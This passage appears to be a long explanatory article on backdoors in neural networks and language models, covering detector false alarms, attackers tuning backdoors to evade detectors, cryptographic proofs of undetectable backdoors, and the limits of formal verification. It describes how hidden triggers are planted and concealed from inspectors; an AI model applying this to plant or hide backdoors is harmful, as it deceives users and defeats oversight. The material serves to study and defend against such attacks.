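The teams also found "natural Trojans", which nobody had planted. A classifier trained on pictures of cows only on grass may learn to label any picture of grass "cow", and an attacker can exploit this mistake like a deliberate backdoor. Detectors such as Neural Cleanse can't always distinguish the two, since in both cases a small change reliably produces one answer. Finding a natural Trojan is still useful to someone who wants a reliable model. But because natural Trojans exist, a reconstructed trigger doesn't prove sabotage, and detectors will inevitably flag some honest developers' models.

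Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. They argue that the number of possible inputs, together with triggers based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation, makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This admission is more credible because the agency had good reason to present its programme as a success. Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks later. The scanner avoids searching every possible input, but only for triggers that are fixed strings, so it does not resolve the report's concern about abstract triggers.

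### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a public repository holds 2,000,000 models and that 200 of them have backdoors. A detector finds 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 180 | 20 | 200 |
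| Clean | 19,998 | 1,979,802 | 1,999,800 |
| Total | 20,178 | 1,979,822 | 2,000,000 |

Only 180 of the 20,178 flagged models, fewer than 1%, have a backdoor. For half of the flagged models to have one, the detector could flag no more than about one clean model in 11,000. Nobody knows whether any current detector is that reliable. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a detector that flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of getting the same result.

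An alarm is much more likely to be correct when there is already reason to suspect the model. If one in ten of the models a company examines has a backdoor, about 91% of the same detector's alarms are correct. A bank that checks a single model from an unknown publisher can therefore trust an alarm more than a repository that scans everything can.

A detector's alarm is also easier to check if it comes with a reconstructed trigger. Other people can put the trigger into prompts and see whether the model misbehaves, which quickly rules out many false alarms. If the detector reports only a high score from a statistical test on the weights, they have no trigger to try, and someone would have to investigate all 20,178 models in another way.

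In this example, passing the test lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in 99,000. But this calculation assumes that the detector finds 90% of the backdoors that real attackers plant.

### Attackers who know the detector

That assumption is doubtful because almost all published detection rates come from backdoors that researchers planted without trying to hide them from the detector. Researchers usually want a backdoor that is easy to measure, so they choose one trigger and one obvious response and train the model until the backdoor works nearly every time, which tends to leave a strong trace. The TrojAI organisers kept the test models hidden, so teams could not tune their detectors to them, but the organisers did not redesign the backdoors to defeat each team's detector.

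If a detector is public, a dishonest publisher can run it before release and keep changing the model until it passes. For instance, Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that further training could make a trigger less fuzzy. A detection rate of 88% on ordinary backdoors is therefore a poor guide to how many the scanner would find once attackers had adapted to it.

Haselhorst and colleagues are among the few who tested whether an attacker can hide a backdoor from a detector. They retrained their Harry Potter model with an added penalty for activations that differed from the anchor's. Without the penalty, the backdoor fired every time it should have, and their method ranked the group of Harry Potter prompts first of 518. In the version that hid the backdoor best, which used the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor fired only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker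 can't hide the backdoor from their method without largely destroying it.

Their figures leave more room for an attacker than this suggests. With a weaker penalty, the backdoor still fired 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group had already dropped to 31st, so an inspector reading only the top ten would miss it. An attacker who wants passwords from thousands of companies might be content with a backdoor that works half the time. This version also fired on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, so users might have noticed it. The researchers tried only one backdoor and one way of hiding it, and they describe the analysis as preliminary.

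Defenders have some advantages. They can keep part of the test secret, such as the prompts, so an attacker can't be sure of passing. They can also rescan downloaded weights, which the attacker can no longer change, whenever someone invents a better detector. Rescanning helps only if a better detector is possible, and for some kinds of backdoor, cryptographers have proved under standard assumptions that no efficient detector exists.

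## Can a backdoor be provably impossible to detect?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest outside company to train a model that decides on loan applications. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell approvals to applicants.

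### Undetectability as a guessing game

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability through a game, as cryptographers usually do. A referee tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she trains a model honestly, and if it lands tails, she uses the attacker's procedure, which plants a backdoor. She gives the model to an inspector who knows both procedures but not the secret key, and the inspector has to guess how the coin landed. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, whose 2026 attack is described below, measure success as

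advantage = |2 × P(correct) − 1|

where P(correct) is the probability of a correct guess. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives 1. An inspector who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient inspector has more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the inspector's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size n, such as n³, rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. "Negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n. Both terms describe what happens as n grows, so the definition gives no guarantee for a model of any particular size.

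A guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable is black-box if it holds only against inspectors who can query the model, and white-box if it also holds against inspectors who have the weights.

"Clean" in this game means "made by the honest procedure", so the result matters in practice only if real developers do something similar.

### Signatures that testers can't forge

Goldwasser and colleagues' first result is a way to backdoor any classifier using digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update comes from its manufacturer. Only someone with a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The backdoored model includes such a check and behaves differently from the original only when the input carries a valid signature. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the two models differ.

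Some detectors succeed because an inexact version of a trigger often works too. They don't help here, because a signature with one wrong digit is invalid. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help either, because each signature works only for its own message.

This guarantee applies only to black-box access. Someone with the weights still can't trigger the backdoor, but might notice the signature check, which the construction isn't designed to hide. Publishing the weights therefore gives defenders a chance of detection that customers of a closed model don't have. That chance may not be very good, because an attacker can build the check from a few ordinary network layers, whose weights would be unlabelled numbers among billions of others.

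The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail if they didn't.

### Hidden patterns in random weights

The second result is white-box but covers a much narrower class of models. Random Fourier features is a method from 2007 for training a network with one hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random and stay that way, and training sets only the last layer. The answer is the sign of

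w₁ cos(2π(g₁ · x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂ · x + b₂)) + …

where x is the input, each g is a list of random weights, each b a random offset, and each w a trained weight.

The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These numbers look like ordinary draws from a bell curve but have a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Plotted as points in space, the lists of weights look like a smooth cloud from most angles, but along the secret direction they form a stack of thin layers, which researchers call "Gaussian pancakes".

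The backdoor works because a cosine changes sign after half a cycle. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every unit by about half a cycle, so every term in the sum changes sign and the answer flips.

Distinguishing these weights from weights without the backdoor requires solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers have shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem, so a general detector for this backdoor would also threaten that encryption.

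In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (September 2026) built the backdoor with standard Python libraries and no cryptographic software. In their main test, the backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time and a clean one 68.4%. Adding the key flipped 87% of the backdoored model's answers, compared with 49% for a random key. With a different setting, the real key flipped 99.8%. Six statistical tests of the weights and answers found no significant difference from a clean model.

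The experiment shows that planting this backdoor takes only ordinary programming skills, but it is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. The models took at most 128 input numbers, and Collins and colleagues did not establish that the underlying problem is hard at that size. They also compared two independently made clean models, reasoning that sufficiently sensitive tests should find a difference between them. The tests found none, so they may also have been too weak to find a backdoor.

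The backdoor also has practical drawbacks. Its owner adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key. Collins and colleagues note that the repeated change might also show up in a log of inputs. A more basic problem is that the backdoor, even if undetectable, gives its owner no special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the owner's.

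Bogdanov and colleagues designed a different backdoor to avoid this. It makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could be useful for fooling a system that matches faces. Under standard assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair. The backdoor is also statistically undetectable, meaning that even an inspector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in detecting it. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 would make this bound about 0.1. However, the first layer must be random and untrained, and the later layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs.

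### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes how to plant an undetectable backdoor in a network trained by any method, provided that the developer obfuscates the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of similar size behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

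In this version of the game, the honest developer also obfuscates its model, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data, so an inspector with all the weights can't tell an obfuscated clean network from an obfuscated backdoored one. But Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient to use in practice. Developers of open-weight models normally publish ordinary weights, so an obfuscated network would itself be suspicious.

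### A backdoor in an already trained classifier

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack closer to current practice. The attacker takes a trained image classifier, alters weights in its final, fully connected layers, and publishes the result. Adding a faint pattern to any image then makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer.

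The proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which data vary most. In the version used here, an inspector receives t lists of d random numbers each and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

no hidden direction: N(0, I)

hidden direction: N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

N stands for a normal (bell-curve) distribution with an average of zero. In the first case, all the numbers are independent and have a variance of 1. In the second, the variance is 1 + θ along a secret direction v, which is sparse: only k of its d entries are nonzero.

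Suppose, for example, that each list has 512 numbers, the hidden direction involves 22 of them equally, and θ is 2. The variance along that direction is 3 instead of 1, which would be obvious to someone who knew the direction. But the variance at each of the 22 positions rises only from 1 to 1 + 2/22 = 1.09. With 44 lists to examine, an estimate of each variance would typically be off by about 0.21, so the increase would be too small to distinguish from noise. There are also about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 positions out of 512, too many to try. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can reliably detect a signal this weak.

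To turn this into a result about backdoors, Choudhary and colleagues needed clean models for comparison. Random Fourier features start from a known distribution of random weights, but a trained classifier is just one file, and nobody can write down the distribution of all the clean classifiers that training might have produced. The researchers therefore made their own reference models by adding random noise to the original. For the weights w leading into one of the altered units, the two versions are

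clean reference: w + η

backdoored: w + η + ξs

where η is the noise, s the hidden sparse direction, and ξ a random number that sets how much of it the unit receives. The backdoor doesn't need the noise to work. The noise hides the pattern and gives the proof a clean model to compare with. Choudhary and colleagues argue that if the noise is small enough, the reference model gives the same answers as the original on almost all inputs, so it must be clean too. Telling the two versions apart then amounts to solving sparse PCA.

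A defender who holds the original weights can subtract them, which leaves either η or η + ξs. Deciding which is still a sparse PCA problem, so the original gives no extra advantage in this game. In practice, though, the defender still learns that somebody altered certain layers, because subtracting the original from an unaltered copy would leave only zeros.

The proof shows only that she can't tell whether that person added a backdoor or harmless noise. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector must not flag a model that behaves exactly like a clean one. That is reasonable for a detector that has to be right about backdoors, but a company can reject an unexplained alteration without proving it malicious. The original weights therefore help a great deal against altered copies, unless the dishonest publisher trained the original and never released it.

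The researchers tested three kinds of classifier on three image collections, with ten backdoored and ten reference models for each of the nine combinations. Depending on the classifier, the trigger produced the attacker's answer in 93.5–99.6% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 61–75% on traffic signs. Three published detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had a mean advantage of 0.12.

Even that figure may overstate how well the detectors work. Each advantage is the absolute difference between the shares of backdoored and clean models flagged, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out in the average. Neural Cleanse had a mean advantage of 0.14, but over all nine configurations it flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 clean ones. UNICORN did somewhat better, flagging 28 backdoored models and 15 clean ones. FeatureRE usually flagged either all the models in a configuration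 or none of them.

Measuring accuracy, a much simpler test, might have worked better. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the reference models averaged 86.8% accuracy and the backdoored ones 78.3%. Judging by the reported spread, a cut-off of 85% would probably have separated most of them. Measuring accuracy is an efficient algorithm, so these models were probably detectable under the game's definition. An ordinary downloader might not benefit, because a dishonest publisher could advertise the lower accuracy. The test would also be much less useful for the Vision Transformer, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

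### How far the proofs reach

The constructions differ in what the inspector can see, which models they cover, and what they assume:

| Construction | What the inspector has | Models covered | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | All weights and training data | One-hidden-layer networks with random first-layer weights | Lattice problems are hard |
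| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | All weights | Networks obfuscated before release | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Sparse PCA (Choudhary and colleagues) | All weights | Trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Similar outputs for distant inputs (Bogdanov and colleagues) | All weights and unlimited computing power | Networks with a random, compressing first layer | None for hiding it, but lattice problems must be hard to keep outsiders from using it |

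These assumptions are not equally secure. Cryptographers have studied lattice problems intensively because encryption standards depend on them. The case that sparse PCA is hard rests on the planted clique conjecture, which is that it is hard to spot a group of people who all know each other in an otherwise random network of acquaintances. Many researchers believe the conjecture, but it supports a weaker guarantee. Choudhary and colleagues show only that an inspector's advantage approaches zero as the layers grow, and can't say how quickly. If, for instance, it fell as 1/log₂ d, where d is the number of inputs to a layer, it would be 0.11 for 512 inputs and still 0.05 for a million.

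None of the white-box proofs covers a language model of the kind developers now publish. The Fourier-feature backdoor adds its key to a few of the input numbers, and the sparse PCA backdoor adds a faint pattern to the whole image. Neither change is possible with text, which is made of separate tokens. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their method to language models, but besides the obfuscation they need a steganographic function, which can hide a secret message in ordinary-looking text. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether their attack could work on language.

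Researchers can't currently prove that a particular backdoor in a language model is impossible to detect, but such backdoors aren't necessarily easier to find than those in the simple networks covered by these proofs. Large language models are less well understood than those networks, so an attacker may be able to hide a backdoor well enough without a proof that it can't be detected.

### When a defender can win

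In the proofs above, a defender has to judge a whole model without seeing the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, studies an easier task. The defender sees the weights and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. This is like monitoring a model while people use it.

In their game, the attacker first chooses a clean function f and a distribution of inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must produce a backdoored function that gives a different answer from f on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

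Picking the trigger at random gives the defender a chance to distinguish f from its backdoored version. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, he could choose an f that already behaved oddly on that input and "backdoor" it by moving the odd behavior to another input. The defender would then have no way to tell which version was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules like "yes if the number is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer for a single number, but none can give yes for 3 and no for 5. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

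So a rarer backdoor is, surprisingly, easier to defend against. The defender uses the suspect function's outputs on random inputs to predict what a normal function would output on the input in question. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's output, she flags the input. A rare backdoor hardly ever affects the samples, so it can't spoil the prediction.

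This condition is hard to meet for a large neural network, because the VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. With a billion weights, the backdoor would have to affect far less than a billionth of inputs. Inputs containing a long random password could be that rare, but the method also takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues then show that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, the voting method gives an efficient defence for that class. A defender can do better still for some classes, such as decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. A uniformly random input has only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a given leaf 20 questions deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs end up that deep.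 A rare backdoor usually needs a deep leaf, so the defender can count the questions and flag any input that takes too many.

The researchers call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer, without trying other inputs. Interpretability researchers hope to do something similar for neural networks, but Christiano and colleagues say there are few examples of such defences so far.

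They also prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all Boolean circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every neural network, even when the defender is looking at the trigger. But the attacker's construction depends on a secret used to build the function, and a defender who had that secret could easily find the trigger. Access to the training process might therefore make detection feasible.

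### Why hard cases don't make every backdoor hard to find

A proof that some backdoors are undetectable doesn't show how many real ones are. Similarly, good encryption exists, but a cipher that moves every letter three places along the alphabet is still easy to break. Detection is impossible only if the attacker uses a suitable construction and implements it correctly. Most of the language models used to test detectors acquired their backdoors from poisoned training examples, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors of this kind that it was tested on.

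Many attackers also lack the control that these constructions require. Someone who posts poisoned web pages can't choose a developer's random numbers or edit the finished weights, and neither can an employee who can only add training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoned data would probably leave statistical traces that existing methods can detect. The developer has the necessary control, and so does anyone who publishes an altered model. An employee who controls only the random number generator could also plant the Fourier-feature backdoor, even if everyone else checked the data and the training code.

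Detectors can therefore still catch careless attackers and those with limited access. They are much less useful for showing that a model from a capable but untrusted developer is free of backdoors, because a model with a well-hidden backdoor would also pass every known test. Goldwasser et al. and Choudhary et al. both recommend more work on neutralising backdoors without finding them first.

The white-box results also limit what an inspector can prove. An efficient method that approved clean models and rejected backdoored ones would tell the two apart, which the proofs rule out for the models they cover. For those models, any efficient method that never approves a backdoored model must therefore also refuse to approve almost all clean ones.

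## What can be formally proved about a neural network?

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a specification on every input in a stated set, whereas detectors look for signs of a backdoor. The proof covers any input in the set that contains a trigger, so nobody has to guess what the trigger is. A verification tool may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input that violates the specification), or run out of time without an answer.

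### What a proof needs

A proof needs a mathematical model of the system, a specification of which outputs are acceptable, and a set of inputs for which the specification must hold. For a network on its own, the model is the easy part because the weights and the functions between the layers already form an exact list of equations, although only someone with white-box access has them.

The most common specification is local robustness, the property that no input within a given distance of a chosen input changes the network's answer. Suppose a classifier gives each possible answer j a score f_j(x) and picks the answer with the highest score. If it answers c for the image x₀, it is locally robust there when

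f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every j ≠ c and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

where ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image. With ε = 1/255, each colour value can move by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so even this tiny change allows up to 3³⁰⁷² different images, a number with 1,466 digits. No test could try them all, but a proof can deal with them together.

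### An example small enough to do by hand

Consider a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One of the two terms is always zero and the other is the absolute value of x, so y lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. The network meets this specification, but a verification tool has to prove it from the equations.

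The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity could have. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], and so does ReLU(−x). Adding the two ranges gives [0, 2], which is too wide to prove the specification. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, but the method ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that overestimates like this can lead such methods to make "stupid mistakes", although the methods often work well in practice.

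Splitting the problem on the sign of x fixes the mistake. If x lies in [0, 1], the first term lies in [0, 1] and the second is exactly 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. If x lies in [−1, 0], the first term is exactly 0 and the second lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every input and give the true range of y, which proves the specification.

### Too many cases

A ReLU neuron is undecided if its input is positive for some of the network inputs being considered and negative for others. Each undecided neuron gives two cases, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ. Even a network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations can't occur. In the example, the two neurons are never both positive, so there are fewer than four cases. But ruling out the impossible combinations also takes computation.

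Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether any input violates a specification of this kind is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as finding a small circuit for a single input.

A logic puzzle called 3-SAT shows why verifying a network is hard. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means determining whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network can add up one such neuron for each clause and subtract the total from 1, so that its output reaches 1 only if every clause is true. A few more neurons can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the output never reaches 1 therefore means proving that the puzzle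 has no solution, so a method that could quickly verify any network could also quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

Verification is hard in the worst case, but some instances can still be solved. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results on 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Brute force on the largest puzzles would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, yet four tools solved all 100 problems within the time limit.

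### Tighter bounds and fewer cases

Verification tools succeed by avoiding most of the cases. Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it lets the input and output of a ReLU be temporarily inconsistent and fixes the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits a neuron into two cases only when it has to. This approach allowed it to analyse networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could.

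The most successful tools today combine linear relaxation with branch and bound. Linear relaxation replaces the bent ReLU function with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both neurons, so the upper lines are

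ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the tool adds the two upper lines, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1. Adding the lower lines, with the same α for both neurons, gives y ≥ αx − αx = 0. These bounds match the true range without any splitting, because each line bounds its neuron as a function of x.

These lines are still approximations. At x = 0, each upper line is at 0.5, while the ReLU is at 0. In a deep network, these gaps accumulate from layer to layer, and the final bound may be too loose to prove the specification. Branch and bound then splits one undecided neuron into its two cases. In each case, one exact line replaces the two approximate ones. The tool recomputes the bounds, drops any case where they now prove the specification, and splits another neuron in each remaining case.

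α,β-CROWN, which a team led from the University of Illinois develops, adjusts the slopes α to make the bounds as tight as possible, using much the same kind of optimisation that trains networks. A second set of adjustable numbers, β, builds the information from each split into the bounds. The calculations run on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once.

### How far the tools get

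α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and each problem consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 specifications and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. Its results varied widely between types of network:

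| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

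Results on ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, show how much verification has improved. Reluplex used the system as a case study in 2017. Verifying its properties then took anywhere from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every problem, taking under two minutes on each.

The difficulty of verifying a network doesn't depend only on its number of parameters. VGGNet16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its specifications let only a single pixel change, which should leave most neurons decided. The CIFAR-100 and transformer problem sets also exclude problems that a simple method could verify, so the shares solved would be higher on a random sample of images.

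A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. No rival produced a counterexample, but the proposers had already excluded images for which a strong attack could find one. They warn that this version of the test may therefore fail to expose tools that "prove" false statements. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other problems, so its perfect score is weak evidence of a breakthrough.

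Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then usually makes more mistakes. The competition included six classifiers trained this way. The best one for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 classified 85.4% of images correctly, but only 60.3% of images were both classified correctly and proved locally robust by α,β-CROWN. A smaller version classified 83.5% correctly, and 66.0% were also proved robust. By comparison, the ordinary Vision Transformer in the sparse PCA experiment was right 97.5% of the time.

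Language models are much larger than any of these networks. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, has about 58 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and over 100,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. DeepSeek-R1 is almost 4,900 times the size of VGGNet16.

### Transformers and text

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. Their attention steps multiply activations by one another, and straight lines approximate products poorly. If x lies in [−1, 1], for instance, interval bounds place x × x in [−1, 1], although it can't be negative. The softmax function, which turns scores into proportions, is also curved, and each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) are among several recent papers that try to find tighter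 bounds for these steps. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced a standard operation with one that is easier to verify.

Text also lacks an obvious measure of distance, since swapping one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody has developed an adequate mathematical model of tokens and the changes that preserve meaning. It is still optimistic that tools will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

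The sentence classifiers in the table avoid the problem by working with numbers. Their designers produced many variants of sentences, such as requests for medical advice, without changing the meaning. A language model turned each variant into a list of numbers, and for each original sentence the designers drew the smallest box that contained all its variants' lists. The specification required a small classifier to give the same correct answer everywhere in the box.

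The tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. The proofs also don't cover variants the designers didn't think of, or the language model that produced the numbers, which is by far the larger part of the system.

### Guarantees with a small chance of error

Randomized smoothing avoids the need to analyse a large network's equations. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then this answer stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

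R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula is exact, but nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. The user estimates it from perhaps thousands of noisy copies of the input and uses a cautious lower value. At a confidence level of 99.9%, the procedure can still give a wrong guarantee up to once in a thousand runs. The guarantee also applies only to the classifier with noise added, which is slower than the original and often less accurate.

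The method only has to run the network, so it needs no access to the weights and works for networks of any size. But it is little help in ruling out backdoors, because a trigger can change the input by far more than the radius of 0.64. A white patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a black background, for example, changes 27 numbers by 1 each, which is a change of length √27 ≈ 5.2.

One can also try to bound how often a language model misbehaves. If three billion random prompts produce no bad answer, one can be about 95% confident that the probability of a bad answer is below one in a billion. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods that estimate rare behaviour from fewer samples, because they don't guarantee an accurate estimate, and proposes a rigorous alternative. But any such bound depends on how often each prompt occurs, so it does little to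 rule out a trigger that an attacker chose for its rarity.

### When the computer departs from the proof

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format isn't precise enough to store 100,000,001. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results from the same weights.

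Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they matter when an input lies close to the boundary between two answers. A proof about the exact equations could then be correct while the network running on a real machine gives the wrong answer. A dishonest developer might also exploit rounding to create a backdoor that works on real machines but doesn't exist in the exact equations.

Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules for this reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside a specification's limits, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as right. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the limits, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the specification only within a margin of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another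 tool's proof. The organisers admit that this makes borderline results repeatable but doesn't establish which answer is right. PyRAT, which came third, does account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Verification tools can contain bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one incorrect result. α,β-CROWN gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. These counts include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. A longer-term aim of the competition is for each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the tool.

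### No formula for "contains no backdoor"

Nobody knows how to write the specification for a language model, so larger computers and better tools would not be enough to certify one. A local robustness proof doesn't exclude a backdoor, because it covers only small changes to an image, such as changes of up to 1/255 in each colour value. If a yellow square makes a classifier misread a stop sign, the square changes some colour values by far more than that, so a backdoored classifier could be proved locally robust on every image.

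Requiring the suspect model to agree with a clean one on every input has two problems. A user who had a clean model could run that instead, and comparing even two small networks is a hard problem in the worst case. For image classifiers, a narrower specification could require that no 3 by 3 pixel patch, placed anywhere on a given picture, changes the answer. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels there are 900 places for the patch, and each of its 27 color values can vary freely. This specification is precise, but it covers only one picture and one kind of trigger, and a clean network might fail it if the patch hid an important detail.

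For a language model, the acceptable outputs are as hard to define as the triggers. To prove that a model writes secure code whatever date the prompt mentions, someone would need a formal definition of "secure code". Programmers can define parts of it, such as never writing outside the memory reserved for a variable, but checking each program the model writes is much easier than proving that the model will never write a bad one. A rule that an agent may upload files only to approved addresses is also precise, but ordinary software can enforce it on every tool call without a proof about the weights.

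Proving that a system "causes no harm" is even harder, because harm depends on the rest of the world. In the comments on a critical post about formal verification, a self-described supporter of verified software gives the example of a program that talks to other machines over the internet. It is possible in principle to prove that the program won't crash, but proving that it will never send a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody's database would require a description of every system it might contact.

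### Guaranteed safe AI

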